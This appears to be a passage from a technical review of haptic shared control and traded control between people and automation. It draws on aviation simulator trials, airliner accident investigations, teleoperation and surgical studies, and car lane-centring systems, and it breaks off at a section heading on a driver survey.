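- The system has clearly defined limits, including moral ones, and some means of staying within them.
- People and automation have compatible pictures of each other and of the situation.
- People have enough ability and authority to control the outcome.
- Each action of the automation can be linked to a person who is aware of being responsible for it.

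Sharing control and trading it tend to fail the third property in different ways. In the emergency experiment by Bhardwaj and colleagues, some drivers sharing control lacked authority because they could not overpower a stiff wheel. When control is traded, a driver who takes over too late has authority but no time to use it. In both cases, the law may hold the driver responsible for something she could not control.

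The standard also doesn't specify whose reasons should take priority. A system that resists dangerous overtaking, such as the one Marcano and colleagues tested, overrides the driver's immediate intention but serves the reasons of the oncoming driver and probably those of regulators. George and colleagues studied only the driver, but accept that manufacturers, regulators and other road users can also be relevant.

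They also acknowledge that a driver can feel in control without having much real influence. Their questionnaire measures only the feeling, so it can't establish that a system meets the standard. Ueda's participants, for example, felt about as much in control with a tenth of the authority as with all of it.

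## Aviation: simulator trials and accident investigations

Pilots have used automatic controls for much longer than drivers have, and official investigators reconstruct accidents second by second. Aviation therefore offers both simulator trials of control sticks that push back against the pilot's hand and detailed records of crews and automation working against each other. The accident records are harder to use as evidence, because most of the crews were not sharing control in the strict sense.

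### How forces reach a pilot's hands

In older airliners, cables and pulleys connect the control column to the elevators, the hinged surfaces on the tail that raise or lower the nose. A linkage also joins the two pilots' columns, so each pilot can feel what the other is doing.

Fly-by-wire aircraft replace control cables with sensors and electrical wires, which carry the pilot's commands to a computer but bring no forces back. *Design of a Haptic Feedback System for Flight Envelope Protection*, by Van Baelen, Ellerbroek and colleagues, describes the passive sidesticks in Airbus airliners as a spring and damper. Their resistance depends only on how the pilot moves the stick, not on what the aircraft is doing.

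An active sidestick contains a motor, so software can stiffen it, shift its resting position or make it vibrate. *Active inceptor tactile cue design and evaluation using a flight simulator environment* describes tests of several such cues, including soft stops, which a pilot can push through, and hard stops, which block the stick.

The stick shaker and the stick pusher are older devices that act on the control column. The shaker vibrates the column when the wing is close to a stall, the point at which air stops flowing smoothly over the wing and lift falls. It only warns the pilot, so it isn't shared control. The pusher moves the column forward to lower the nose.

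Airbus aircraft also limit the pilot's commands near the edge of the flight envelope, the range of speeds, loads and wing angles in which the aircraft can fly safely. In *Flying by Feeling*, Van Baelen, van Paassen and colleagues (2021) class this protection as sharing in which the computer mixes the two intentions "under the hood", which makes it a case of blended commands. A passive stick feels the same whether or not the software is limiting the pilot, and even after a sensor failure has removed some of the protection.

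### NASA's trials of the horse-inspired flight mode

NASA's design fits the strict definition of haptic shared control much better. In *Haptic-Multimodal Flight Control System Update*, Goodrich, Schutte and Williams explain that the pilot and the automation both push on one active stick, and that the stick's position is the only steering command that reaches the flight computer. The terms "tight rein" and "loose rein" come from a comparison with a horse and rider. Under tight rein, the pilot flies and the automation pushes back only near hazards, while under loose rein the automation follows a path.

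The pilot chooses a path by pointing the aircraft at it on the display and pulling a trigger. If the automation is holding a heading, a moderate push on the stick changes the heading, and a harder push returns the aircraft to tight rein. The pilot can therefore adjust or overrule the automation by varying how hard they push.

The designers worried that turbulence would make this unworkable. *Piloted Evaluation of the H-Mode, a Variable Autonomy Control System* describes how they tested it with five pilots in a moving simulator. Goodrich and colleagues report that turbulence usually made the ratings slightly worse, but all five pilots found the system easy or very easy to learn. The trial had few pilots and no comparison with an ordinary autopilot, so it shows only that the idea is workable.

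*Towards an Improved Pilot-Vehicle Interface for Highly Automated Aircraft*, by Schutte, Goodrich and Williams, reports a larger trial that did include a comparison. In a desktop simulator, 24 pilots flew routes around a fictitious island by hand, with full automation, and with a simplified version of the NASA system, while doing sums and watching for coloured dots. On one flight, the automation switched off without any alert.

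| | By hand | NASA stick | Full automation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilots who preferred it for flying alone | 3 | 15 | 6 |
| Pilots who preferred it with the extra tasks | 1 | 16 | 7 |
| Average time to notice the failure | – | 26 seconds | 117 seconds |

The failure took a different form in each condition, which makes the difference in noticing it less impressive than it looks. With full automation, the failure happened during a turn, and the aircraft kept circling until the pilot noticed. With the NASA stick, the automation always disengaged at the end of a straight segment, and the pilot flew the turn and pulled the trigger to re-engage it. After the failure, pulling the trigger did nothing. Pilots will notice a failure sooner when they have just given a command and it has had no effect.

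The statistics are also weaker than they appear. The published figures imply eight pilots in each condition, with times that varied far more under full automation (a standard deviation of 117 seconds, compared with 7). Schutte and colleagues' test assumes similar variation in both groups. A version without this assumption gives a p-value of about 0.06, just above the usual 0.05 threshold for significance.

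The automation released control at every turn, so this simplified version was close to traded control with frequent, planned handovers. Schutte and colleagues wanted pilots to act at regular intervals to keep them engaged, and a vibration in the stick reminded them when a turn was due. The benefit may have come from those regular tasks rather than from feeling the automation move the stick. Testing a passive stick with the same reminders would have helped separate the two explanations.

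When the researchers blanked the screens and asked about the flight, pilots answered 67% of the questions correctly with the NASA stick and 62% with full automation, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The two papers differ on whether the participants were qualified to fly on instruments, but neither describes them as airline crew.

### Letting pilots feel the limits

Researchers at Delft tested whether forces could show pilots how close they were to the edge of the flight envelope. All three of their designs used a simulated aircraft that flew like an Airbus A320.

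The first design gave a single tick as the aircraft left the safe range, stiffened the stick as the aircraft neared the limit, and shifted the stick's resting position when the pilot had to correct. It also shook the stick at low speed. Eleven Airbus pilots flew through windshear (a sudden change of wind) and icing. Van Baelen and colleagues found no significant change in performance, safety margins or workload, although the pilots said they felt more aware of the situation.

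The second design only vibrated, in a pattern that showed which way to move the stick. The vibrations were a warning, and any sharing of control still took place inside the computer. In windshear, twenty-four private pilots lost an average of 286 metres of height with the vibrations and 294 metres without them, which is no real difference. Those who started with the vibrations seemed to learn faster, but the statistics did not confirm this.

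The third design was haptic shared control near the limits. The stick stiffened against movements that would worsen the problem and moved towards the position that would correct it. *Evaluating Stick Stiffness and Position Guidance for Feedback on Flight Envelope Protection*, by Van Baelen, van Paassen and colleagues (2021), compares three groups of private pilots, 36 in all. In their first windshear, pilots with this guidance lost 316 metres on average, compared with 394 for those with no feedback and 400 for those with vibrations.

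Van Baelen and colleagues conclude that guidance improved safety from the first use. They measured safety by how far and how long the wing exceeded its maximum angle to the airflow. Guidance did better than vibrations (p < 0.005), but its advantage over no feedback could be chance (p = 0.1). With practice, pilots without feedback reached a similar level of safety.

When the researchers removed the guidance after four runs, the pilots' safety results worsened, and some pilots said they were missing information. Petermeijer and colleagues found a similar after-effect when a guiding steering wheel stopped helping before a bend. The after-effect could matter more in an aircraft, because the sensor failure that causes the emergency might also remove the guidance.

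The pilots in these experiments knew how the feedback worked and that an emergency might come. A sudden push from the stick could startle an unprepared pilot, who may not know the reason for it. De Rooij, Van Baelen and colleagues propose explaining the forces with symbols on the flight display (*Supplementing Haptic Feedback in Flight Envelope Protection Through Visual Display Indications*). Engineers are still developing the sticks. *Active Sidestick Control Integration for Enhanced Aircraft Flight Envelope Protection (2024)* describes one that exchanges signals with a simulated airliner.

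### China Airlines 140: pushing against the autopilot

On 26 April 1994, the first officer of an Airbus A300 was flying an approach to Nagoya by hand when he accidentally triggered the lever for a go-around, in which an aircraft abandons its landing and climbs away. Thrust increased and the aircraft rose above its descent path. The Aircraft Accident Investigation Commission's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (1996) describes what happened next.

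Thirteen seconds later, one of the pilots switched on both autopilots, probably to get back to the descent path. Investigators could not determine which pilot it was. The flight system was still in go-around mode, so the autopilots commanded a climb while the first officer pushed the control wheel forward to descend.

His push overrode the autopilots' control of the elevators, but they still controlled the horizontal stabiliser, the much larger tail surface to which the elevators are attached. They tilted the stabiliser from 5.3° to its limit of 12.3° to raise the nose. The first officer felt the wheel resisting strongly and pressed a switch that would normally have adjusted the stabiliser and relieved the force, but it did not work while the autopilots were on.

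The captain was not holding the controls, so he could not feel how heavy the wheel was. He kept telling the first officer to push, and the first officer was slow to report the resistance. After 31 seconds, the first officer switched the autopilots off, but the stabiliser stayed where it was. An automatic protection against stalling then increased thrust, which pushed the nose up further. The captain took over and pushed the wheel fully forward, but the nose rose to more than 52° and the aircraft stalled. It hit the ground 100 seconds after the first officer had triggered the lever.

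This was shared control in the sense that the crew and the autopilots were controlling the aircraft's pitch at the same time, and either could do so alone. But they were moving different control surfaces, and the wheel's position no longer determined the pitch. The arrangement therefore did not meet the condition Abbink and colleagues set for haptic shared control in 2011.

The conflict at Nagoya also differed from one between a driver and a steering-wheel motor, whose resistance ends as soon as it switches off. The autopilots kept moving the stabiliser as long as the first officer opposed them, and the effect of that movement remained after the conflict ended. He could feel resistance in the control wheel, but not how far the stabiliser had moved.

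Other cues were poor. Two trim wheels turned beside the pilots' seats, but it was night and the cockpit was dark. Airbus had planned to have a sound play whenever the stabiliser moved. After the British regulator asked for it to sound less during automatic landings, the company removed it from automatic flight altogether.

This aircraft let pilots help the autopilot by pressing on the wheel in some situations, such as when the aircraft was joining the radio beams that guide a landing. The Aircraft Accident Investigation Commission suggests that experience of this feature may have led the crew to believe they could safely push against the autopilots throughout an approach. If so, a form of shared control that worked in one mode encouraged a mode error in another.

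Crews had similar trouble in 1985, 1989 and 1991, though the causes differed. In 1993 Airbus offered a modification that would disconnect the autopilot in go-around mode if a pilot pushed with more than 15 kilograms of force (about 147 newtons) above 400 feet. That is nine times the force needed at the rim of a steering wheel to reach a 3 N·m threshold. Airbus called the change "recommended", and the airline planned to make it when its flight computers needed repair. The Commission judged that the modification would have prevented the stabiliser from reaching its dangerous position.

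After the accident, regulators made the modification compulsory. The Aircraft Accident Investigation Commission records that the NTSB, the American accident investigator, wanted the autopilot to disconnect whenever the pilot made a firm input, at any height and in any mode. The official remedy for this conflict was therefore traded control, with the autopilot switching off once the pilot's input passed a threshold.

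### Colgan Air 3407: pulling against the stick pusher

On 12 February 2009, a Colgan Air turboprop was approaching Buffalo on autopilot when the crew let its speed fall too low. As the aircraft slowed, the autopilot trimmed the nose up. At 131 knots the stick shaker started and the autopilot switched off, so the captain received a stall warning and control of the aircraft at almost the same time.

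The NTSB found that the control columns moved back within half a second, which is the wrong response to an approaching stall. The aircraft had not yet stalled. The crew had set a switch for icing conditions, which, according to FlightGlobal, makes the stall warning start at a speed 20 knots higher. One of the official findings, reproduced in the FAA's *Colgan Findings* (2022), is that the captain caused the wing to stall by pulling back on the column.

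The stick pusher activated about seven seconds after the shaker, and twice more in the next 16 seconds. According to NTSB slides, the captain pulled against it each time. The recording ended about 27 seconds after the first warning, and 50 people died.

This case comes closest of the four to haptic shared control. Pilot and machine applied opposing forces to one column, and designers had made the pusher weak enough for the pilot to overpower. But a pusher acts only briefly and in one direction, and it cannot fly the aircraft, so it is hard to classify, like automatic emergency braking.

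The captain acted like some drivers in Bhardwaj and colleagues' emergency experiment, who interfered with a light motor that was steering correctly. A stronger stick pusher might have prevented this stall, but it would be more dangerous if a faulty sensor triggered it near the ground.

Trim removes steady forces from the controls. Even if the captain had been holding the column all along, the forces alone might have given him little warning of the falling speed, though he might have felt the column move.

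### Air France 447: two sticks that don't move together

On 1 June 2009, an Air France Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris lost reliable airspeed readings because its speed-measuring tubes were blocked. The autopilot disconnected and the stall protection switched off. The French investigators, the BEA, describe what followed in their *Final Report on the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012). According to Lacagnina's summary in *Sustained Stall*, the pilot flying unintentionally raised the nose steeply while levelling the wings, and the aircraft then stalled.

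Airbus sidesticks move independently, so neither pilot can feel the other's input. If both pilots use their sticks at once, the computer adds their commands, up to the most that one stick can command. If one pilot pulls fully back while the other pushes halfway forward, the aircraft responds as it would to a single stick pulled halfway back. A light and a recorded voice warn that both sticks are in use, and either pilot can hold down a button to take priority.

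Cockpit rules allow only one pilot to fly at a time. Smithsonian Magazine's *The Verdict on Air France 447* notes that the more senior of the two first officers sometimes made control inputs while the other was the designated flying pilot, and that they never seemed to agree clearly on who was in control. AVweb's *Air France Flight 447 Final Report* quotes the BEA's conclusion that the failure to understand the situation and the breakdown in cooperation "fed on each other".

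This was a blend of two people's commands. It was not shared control with automation, because the autopilot was off, but it illustrates how confusing a blend can be when nobody can feel it. Van Baelen and colleagues say only that the lack of physical feedback might have contributed.

Linked controls would not necessarily have saved the aircraft, because a pilot who feels a colleague pulling back still has to recognise that the input is wrong. On the Colgan flight, both columns moved back, and the NTSB's account describes the first officer raising the flaps but mentions no attempt to push her column forward.

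### The two 737 MAX accidents

The Boeing 737 MAX had software called MCAS, which tilted the stabiliser to lower the nose when the wing met the air at too steep an angle. It operated while the pilots were flying by hand and relied on one sensor at a time. The sensor in use gave false readings on Lion Air flight 610 in October 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 in March 2019. MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down on both flights, and both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people in total.

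The crews pulled back on their columns, which became very heavy, while the same false reading kept the captain's stick shaker going. On earlier 737s, pulling back stopped automatic nose-down trim, but Boeing had disabled that safeguard for MCAS. The pilots could interrupt MCAS with the trim switches on their control wheels, but it could start again five seconds after they released the switches.

The Lion Air captain corrected the trim more than 20 times before handing control to the first officer, whose shorter corrections did not keep up with MCAS. By holding the aircraft level, the captain may have made it harder for the first officer to see how much correction it needed. Boeing had not told airline pilots about MCAS before this accident.

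The Ethiopian crew did know of it and cut power to the trim motor. They were flying so fast that they could not turn the trim wheel by hand. When they restored power, MCAS lowered the nose again.

The pilots and MCAS both acted on the aircraft's pitch at the same time, but this was not shared control by the strict definition, because MCAS could not have flown the aircraft by itself and did not act through the column. As at Nagoya, the automation kept moving the stabiliser while the crew could feel only the resulting force on the column.

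Boeing's redesigned MCAS compares readings from two sensors and normally acts only once for each steep-angle event. Boeing also limited how far MCAS can move the stabiliser, so that a pilot can always counter it by pulling on the column. This limit is much like a cap on haptic authority.

### Why trading control suits airliners better than cars

Most handovers in an airliner are the pilots' choice. Earlier in the approach to Nagoya, the first officer switched off both autopilots to fly by hand, with the captain's agreement, and had no difficulty. Car designers worry instead about takeovers that begin when the automation disengages itself or fails.

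Pilots also have far more training than drivers. Goodrich and colleagues cite data from the 1990s indicating that a private pilot needed about 150 hours of flying to qualify on instruments. Their example of driver education consists of 24 hours in a classroom and 40 hours of supervised driving. Airline pilots have much more experience still. The Colgan captain had flown 3,379 hours, and even the Nagoya first officer had flown more than 1,600.

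An airliner's second pilot can monitor the first, and the two announce when control passes between them. This procedure depends on clear language. When the Nagoya captain said "disengage it," it was unclear what he wanted disengaged, and the Aircraft Accident Investigation Commission recommended standard terms for such instructions. Regulators can also change flight procedures faster than a car maker can retrain its customers. After the Nagoya accident, American operators had ten days to revise their flight manuals.

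Pilots also usually have more time than drivers, especially at cruising height. The Air France crew had over four minutes between losing the autopilot and hitting the sea. The Nagoya crew had 100 seconds and the Colgan crew about 27, while drivers in Bhardwaj and colleagues' emergency experiment had one second.

Training and time were still not enough in the accidents, because the crews did not understand what their aircraft was doing. They make traded control safer mainly when pilots can use them to work that out. A driver who gets the wheel back without warning has even less chance to do so, which supports keeping drivers involved. However, a force on the wheel wouldn't necessarily help the driver understand the problem.

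### Flights that leave no report

Accident investigators study flights where something went badly wrong. If a pilot feels the stick pusher, lets the column move forward and lands safely, there may be no public investigation.

Accident reports can be accurate about each crash and still give a misleading picture of stick pushers. Suppose pushers activate correctly on 100 flights, pilots yield on 98 of them, and the other two crash. Investigators who look only at the crashes will find that pilots resisted the pusher every time, although they resisted it on only 2% of the flights.

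Investigators also cannot always establish why a crew acted as it did. The recordings from Nagoya captured speech and control movements, but neither pilot survived to describe what he believed. The Commission offers three possible reasons why the captain kept telling the first officer to push. He may not have known the autopilots were on, he may have thought they had left go-around mode, or he may have believed that pushing against them was safe. Each would call for a different remedy, such as a clearer display of whether the autopilot is on, a better indication of its mode, or more training.

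To estimate how often pilots resist a stick pusher that has activated correctly, researchers would need data from every activation, including those on flights that landed normally. Airlines already collect some of this data through programmes that analyse recordings from routine flights.

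## Remote operation: trials of guiding forces for robots, drones and surgery

People use teleoperation for work inside nuclear reactors, on the seabed or in spaces too small for hands. The operator moves a handle, a robot copies the movement, and a camera shows the result.

Shared control suits remote operation better than it suits driving. A single camera gives a flat picture, so the operator may not be able to tell whether a tool is level with a hole or just below it, and the picture may arrive late. The software often has exact drawings of the equipment, while the operator knows what the job is for and can cope when a bolt has seized.

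Even with such good drawings, the software may not be able to do the job alone. Boessenkool, Abbink and colleagues argue in *A Task-Specific Analysis of the Benefit of Haptic Shared Control During Telemanipulation* that full automation needs complete information and a very accurate robot, which remote sites rarely offer. Guidance can be less exact because a person corrects it, but it still needs some model of the site, and many remote jobs take place where nobody has one.

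### Software walls and channels

Virtual fixtures are simulated surfaces that keep an operator's hand from straying. Abbott, Marayong and Okamura, in *Haptic Virtual Fixtures*, divide them into guidance fixtures, which keep a tool on a path, and forbidden-region fixtures, which keep it out of an area.

The simplest wall follows the rule for a spring:

F = k · x

where x is how far the tool has gone past the boundary and k is the wall's stiffness. Before the tool reaches the boundary, the force is zero. With a stiffness of 2,000 newtons per metre, a tool 3 mm past the boundary meets a force of 6 newtons, about the weight of 600 grams. An operator who pushes with 20 newtons comes to rest 10 mm inside the wall, so the designer has to place the boundary a little short of whatever it protects. The motor also has a limit. If it can produce no more than 35 newtons, the wall stops getting firmer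 17.5 mm in, and a determined operator can push through.

A channel resists sideways departures from a path with a force proportional to their distance from it. Boessenkool and colleagues used a gentle stiffness of 120 newtons per metre, so a hand heading 2 cm off the path felt a force of 2.4 newtons. Their channel never pushed the hand forwards, and the robot stopped if the operator stopped.

The first virtual fixtures used physical acrylic sheets as walls. In *The Use of Virtual Fixtures as Perceptual Overlays to Enhance Operator Performance* (Rosenberg, 1992), eight people moved a peg between holes with a robot arm that copied their own arm movements. They watched through a video link and could feel no forces from the robot. They could touch the sheets but not see them. Rosenberg used sheets so that the motors of the time would not limit the result. Moving the peg took 1.62 seconds on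 average without help, and 1.05 seconds with a flat surface under the hand and a slanting wall that guided it towards the target hole.

Practice probably explains part of that gain. Three sessions later, a group of six averaged 1.27 seconds without walls, and compared with that, the best walls saved closer to a fifth of the time than a third. Touch also helped even when it didn't guide the working hand. When participants rested their idle left hand on a surface near the holes, the time fell from 1.27 to 1.08 seconds.

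### When signals arrive late

When the picture is delayed, operators tend to move a little, stop to see what happened, and move again. *The Use of Virtual Fixtures to Enhance Operator Performance* (Rosenberg, 1993) tested six people on the peg task with delays typical of controlling a robot in high orbit from the ground.

| Average time to move the peg | No delay | 250 ms delay | 450 ms delay |
|---|---|---|---|
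| No walls | 1.27 s | 1.73 s | 1.84 s |
| Surface for the idle hand | 1.08 s | 1.34 s | 1.54 s |
| Best funnel | 1.04 s | 1.08 s | 1.06 s |

The delay made almost no difference with the funnel, since the funnel's forces were produced at the operator's end and did not have to travel. This works only when the software knows in advance where things are, as it did here because the holes never moved.

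Forces that come from the remote site, however, are sensitive to delay. In the theory of two springs on a wheel, a short delay reduces damping by the stiffness times the delay. In one simulated robot described below, the coupling between handle and robot had a stiffness of 2,000 newtons per metre and a damping of 14 newton-seconds per metre. By that rule, a delay of 7 milliseconds would cancel all of this damping, leaving only what the operator's arm supplies. A softer coupling of 300 newtons per metre, with a damping of 10.5, would lose its damping only at 35 milliseconds, but it would make contact feel vague. Even a stable force can mislead if it is late. With a delay of a quarter of a second, a hand moving at 10 cm per second travels another 2.5 cm before it feels the robot touch something.

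### Remote handling, phase by phase

In 2013 Boessenkool and colleagues had nine men with no experience of teleoperation move a spanner through a set of points, bring it up to a bolt, slide it over the head and turn it. They did this with the spanner in their hands, with a robot that relayed contact forces, and with a robot that relayed none. Guiding forces saved 1.4, 2.2 and 3.4 seconds respectively, so they helped most when the operator had the least feedback.

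The time saved depended on the phase of the task. In all three conditions, guidance made people faster at moving the spanner through the air and at sliding it over the bolt head, where position and angle matter most. Once the spanner is on the bolt, the bolt already guides the hand, and guidance made turning significantly faster only when people held the spanner themselves.

Participants took about as long with guidance but no contact forces as they did when holding the spanner in their own hands without guidance. Nine people are too few to establish that the two times are equal, but the result suggests that designers may gain more from guidance than from better force feedback. Participants also strayed 38 to 56% less from the intended path. That figure is less impressive, because the guidance steered them along that path and someone moving freely had little reason to follow it exactly.

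Self-reported workload fell by 28% with the spanner in hand and by 39% with the robot that relayed no forces. The 18% drop with the force-relaying robot could be due to chance. In 9 to 14% of the trials, the operator and the guidance pulled against each other because they were heading for different points on the route. These conflicts arose even though the software had chosen the route and shown it on the screen. Participants resolved them quickly and were still faster overall.

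### How much error cancels the benefit

Most experiments base their guidance on a perfect model of the site, but real equipment bends. At ITER, an experimental fusion reactor under construction, operators will have to replace nine-ton segments by remote control, and the handling machine can sag 80 mm from its modeled position. Even a model that updates as the machine bends can be off by about 5 mm.

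In 2015 van Oosterhout, Wildenbeest and colleagues, in *Haptic Shared Control in Tele-Manipulation*, measured what such errors cost. Fourteen people used a simulated robot to put a welding tool into a horizontal tube 30 mm across, with a clearance of 0.1 mm. The guidance was accurate, or aimed 7.5 or 17.5 mm too high or too low, in random order. Participants knew that it might be wrong. They saw the tube only from above, so they could not see a vertical error. These are the average times when the handle relayed contact forces well:

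| Guidance | Moving to the tube | Lining up | Pushing in | Whole task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.3 s | 5.8 s | 5.1 s | 15.8 s |
| Accurate | 3.7 s | 3.6 s | 3.0 s | 10.9 s |
| 7.5 mm too high | 3.8 s | 3.4 s | 4.0 s | 11.8 s |
| 7.5 mm too low | 4.1 s | 3.5 s | 5.6 s | 13.8 s |
| 17.5 mm too high | 3.9 s | 4.1 s | 5.5 s | 14.2 s |
| 17.5 mm too low | 4.1 s | 4.5 s | 10.2 s | 19.6 s |

The whole task includes a final twist that took less than a second.

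Inaccurate guidance was often better than none. When the guidance aimed too low, its benefit disappeared at an error of about 11 mm, roughly a third of the tube's width, as estimated from a straight line between the averages. When it aimed too high, some benefit remained even at 17.5 mm. The estimate is rough because van Oosterhout and colleagues tested inaccurate guidance against accurate guidance, not against unaided work.

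Nearly all the harm came while participants were pushing the tool in. In open space, a path that is a centimetre off does no harm. Inside the tube, guidance with a stiffness of 300 newtons per metre that is aimed 17.5 mm too low presses the tool against the wall with about 5 newtons, and the tool jams. Aiming too low was worse partly because of where the robot gripped the tool. A designer therefore can't predict how much harm an error will do from its size alone.

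The researchers expected that people would notice wrong guidance sooner if the handle relayed contact forces more faithfully, but they found no evidence of this. They suggest that operators can't easily separate the guidance from the contact forces because they feel both through the hand at once. A jammed tool and a mistaken guide both feel like resistance. The study is a fairly direct test of whether people can detect an automation's errors by touch alone, but with 14 people it could have missed a modest effect.

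Another problem appeared in a pilot study, where several operators let the guidance carry about half the weight of their arm, which pulled the tool steadily below the path. The researchers had to add an upward force to compensate. Drivers who rest their hands on a steering wheel that guides them would be doing something similar.

### Drones and repelling force fields

A drone flying between buildings has no fixed path to guide it along, so researchers at Delft surrounded it with an artificial force field. A laser scanner measures the distance to nearby obstacles. When an obstacle is inside the field, the system pushes the operator's control stick in the direction away from the obstacle. The field stretches in the direction of flight as the drone speeds up.

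Lam, Delannoy and colleagues (2005), in *Effects of Haptic Feedback*, found that operators with haptic feedback kept farther from obstacles and spent less time dangerously close to them. The forces helped most when the operator's view was poor. Later experiments by Lam and two colleagues also found significantly fewer collisions, according to Ho, Borst and colleagues (2017), in *Increasing Acceptance of Haptic Feedback on UAV Teleoperations by Visualizing Force Fields*. But workload went up, especially physical effort and frustration, and operators called the forces "too strong" at times and "unpredictable".

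This is the opposite of the spanner result, where guidance lowered workload. One likely reason is that the spanner's guidance pulled towards a route the operator had agreed to follow, while the force field only pushes away from obstacles. It pushes just as hard when the operator has seen the wall and means to fly past it. In a narrow corridor, it pushes away from both walls at once. Such force fields can make self-flying robots swing from side to side or fail to pass through a gap, and Lam and colleagues designed some of their tasks to check for the same problems when a person is steering.

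Ho and colleagues tried to make the forces easier to understand by drawing the field on the operator's map. Twelve men flew 108 runs with either no drawing or one of two designs, and the forces were always on. The drawings did not reduce collisions, of which there were 26 in total, 15 in the narrow corridor. Participants said the more literal drawing helped them see when the stick was about to push. Despite the paper's title, acceptance ratings rose only slightly, and the rise was not statistically significant.

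Weakening the guiding forces may help operators more than explaining them. A push moves the stick farther when the operator's arm is relaxed, as it does with a steering wheel. For example, if a relaxed arm and the stick together had a stiffness of 100 newtons per metre, a 2-newton push would move the stick 2 cm. A designer who assumed that the arm was braced, making the combination five times as stiff, would choose 10 newtons for the same movement. That force would push a relaxed hand 10 cm to the side, so the operator would have to tense up against every push.

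In *Neuromuscular-system-based tuning of a haptic shared control interface for UAV teleoperation* (2017), Smisek, Sunil and colleagues measured how much ten people's relaxed arms yielded and set the guiding forces accordingly. In a simulated surveillance flight with 12 operators, this tuning reduced workload and improved situational awareness compared with settings that ignored the arm. People accepted overly strong forces less readily than no forces at all, so Lam's operators may have disliked the strength of the help more than being helped. *SoftNash* (2025) proposes treating operator and fixture as two players in a game and softening the fixture so that it doesn't work against the operator.

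### Surgery: a better cut and a better outcome

Rosenberg's example of a useful fixture was an imaginary sheet of glass inside a patient, with a groove to guide the scalpel and a surface to stop it from going too deep. Orthopaedic surgeons now use something close to this. They plan the cut on a scan, then hold a cutting tool mounted on a robot arm, which lets the tool move freely inside the planned boundary and resists when it reaches the edge. The method suits bone because bone is rigid, so it keeps the shape it had in the scan. Soft tissue shifts as soon as the surgeon touches it, which leaves the boundary in the wrong place.

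Trials of partial knee replacement show why accuracy and outcome need separate tests. In *Hands-On Robotic Unicompartmental Knee Replacement* (2006), Cobb and colleagues randomly assigned 27 patients to surgery with or without a robot of this kind. Every knee in the robot group was within 2° of the planned alignment, compared with 40% in the conventional group. A larger randomised trial in Glasgow also found that the robot placed implants closer to the plan. *Robotic-Arm-Assisted vs Conventional Unicompartmental Knee Arthroplasty* (Gilmour and colleagues, 2018) followed up the Glasgow patients and found no significant overall difference between the two groups' outcomes after two years.

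Both results can be true, because the robot helps the surgeon carry out the plan, but recovery also depends on whether the plan was right, on the soft tissue around the joint and on rehabilitation. Small alignment errors may matter little, or only when an implant wears out after ten or fifteen years. The two Glasgow groups also received different implants, so the trial can't isolate the effect of the boundary.

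*An Open-Source ROS 2 Framework for Shared Control in Surgical Teleoperation* (2026) sets out a laboratory comparison of two kinds of guiding force with unaided control on a research version of the da Vinci surgical robot. Participants work from an ordinary flat monitor, which makes depth hard to see. The researchers count how often participants touch a wire, time them, and ask about workload and sense of agency. Fewer touches would mean better control of the instrument under these conditions, but wouldn't show how the guiding forces affect bleeding or healing in patients.

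### Driving a car from a distance

A remote driver has the same poor view and delay as other remote operators, but must also deal with road speeds and traffic. If the total delay is a quarter of a second, a car at 50 km/h will have moved 3.5 metres past the scene the driver was responding to by the time a turn of the wheel takes effect.

Guiding forces have the same problem if the car calculates them and sends them back over the same link. If the car drifts left, the push to the right may not reach the driver until the car is already coming back, and may then send it too far right. A designer could avoid this by calculating the forces at the driver's desk from a stored map, as with Rosenberg's funnel. This could work for kerbs and lane lines if the software can estimate where the car is now, but it can't work for a pedestrian who has just stepped out.

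Moving obstacles are difficult even without a long delay. *Haptic support for avoiding static and dynamic obstacles in UAV tele-operation* re-examined the drone force field and found that it would not work well enough against them, because it does not account for where an obstacle will be. The researchers replaced the field with a method that takes the obstacle's speed and direction into account.

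The car could instead correct the steering itself, without waiting for the driver. This is faster, but it is a form of blended commands, and she learns of the correction only when the picture changes. Delay therefore forces a choice between a timely correction and one the driver can feel as it happens. The car could correct at once and then move her wheel to tell her, but she would feel the correction only after it had ended.

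### What carries over to ordinary driving

The size of the benefit probably doesn't carry over to driving. In a reactor, the software starts from engineering drawings of stationary objects, and trained operators follow a planned sequence of steps. Serious guidance errors should be rarer there than on a public road, where software has to continually work out the lane from worn paint and other people's movements.

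The pattern of harm is more likely to carry over to driving. A reference path that is 20 cm off should matter little in a wide, empty lane but a great deal between roadwork cones. The mechanics of the human arm are also the same in a car, so the finding that people prefer no forces to excessive ones is relevant to steering wheels.

The largest difference from driving is time. With the worst guidance in van Oosterhout's experiment, people took about 8.6 seconds longer than with accurate guidance, as they worked out why the tool had jammed. They had time to stop and think, but a car at 100 km/h travels about 240 metres in those 8.6 seconds. But a driver who is watching the road can see that the car is heading for the wrong place, whereas the experiment deliberately used a camera angle that hid this kind of error from the operators. Their difficulty is closer to that of a driver who has looked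 away and can only feel the wheel.

Most of these trials also compared guidance with no guidance, so they can't show whether sharing control is better than trading it. Nobody had analysed in depth when each method is useful, so Hofland, Wildenbeest and colleagues compared the two on a remotely controlled household robot. They tested both methods with the same models, some accurate and others slightly offset.

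## Cars on the road: driver surveys, crash data and rules

Car makers sell three main kinds of steering assistance. Lane-keeping assistance nudges the car back only when it drifts towards the edge of its lane, much like the bandwidth guidance in Petermeijer's simulator. Lane centring steers all the time, and makers usually combine it with adaptive cruise control to form a Level 2 system. Hands-free systems are lane centring systems that let the driver take her hands off the wheel on certain roads, though she still has to watch the traffic.

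Lane centring is shared control only if it stays on while the driver steers. Mueller, Montgomery and colleagues (2024), in *Design intent gets lost in translation*, sorted four makers' systems by this test:

| | Stays on while the driver steers within the lane | Switches off |
|---|---|---|
| Hands required on the wheel | Nissan ProPILOT Assist | Tesla Autopilot |
| Hands-free on some roads | Ford BlueCruise | General Motors Super Cruise |

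The table describes these systems as they were in 2023 and early 2024. A software update can change how a car responds to steering, so a car on sale in late 2026 may behave differently. GM's system came back on by itself, but only after the driver had re-centred the car and the cameras could detect the lane lines.

Cooperative steering and hands-free driving are separate choices. Ford drivers could feel the steering motor whenever they held the wheel, but on some roads they didn't have to hold it.

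According to Mueller and colleagues, some systems that stay on still resist so strongly that drivers complain of "fighting" them. In other makers' systems, the motor resists firmly at first, but the resistance drops quickly as the driver keeps turning. This makes it easier to go from hands-free to hands-on driving, but if the resistance drops too fast, the wheel could jump, as it can when automation switches off at a threshold.

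### A survey of 1,260 owners

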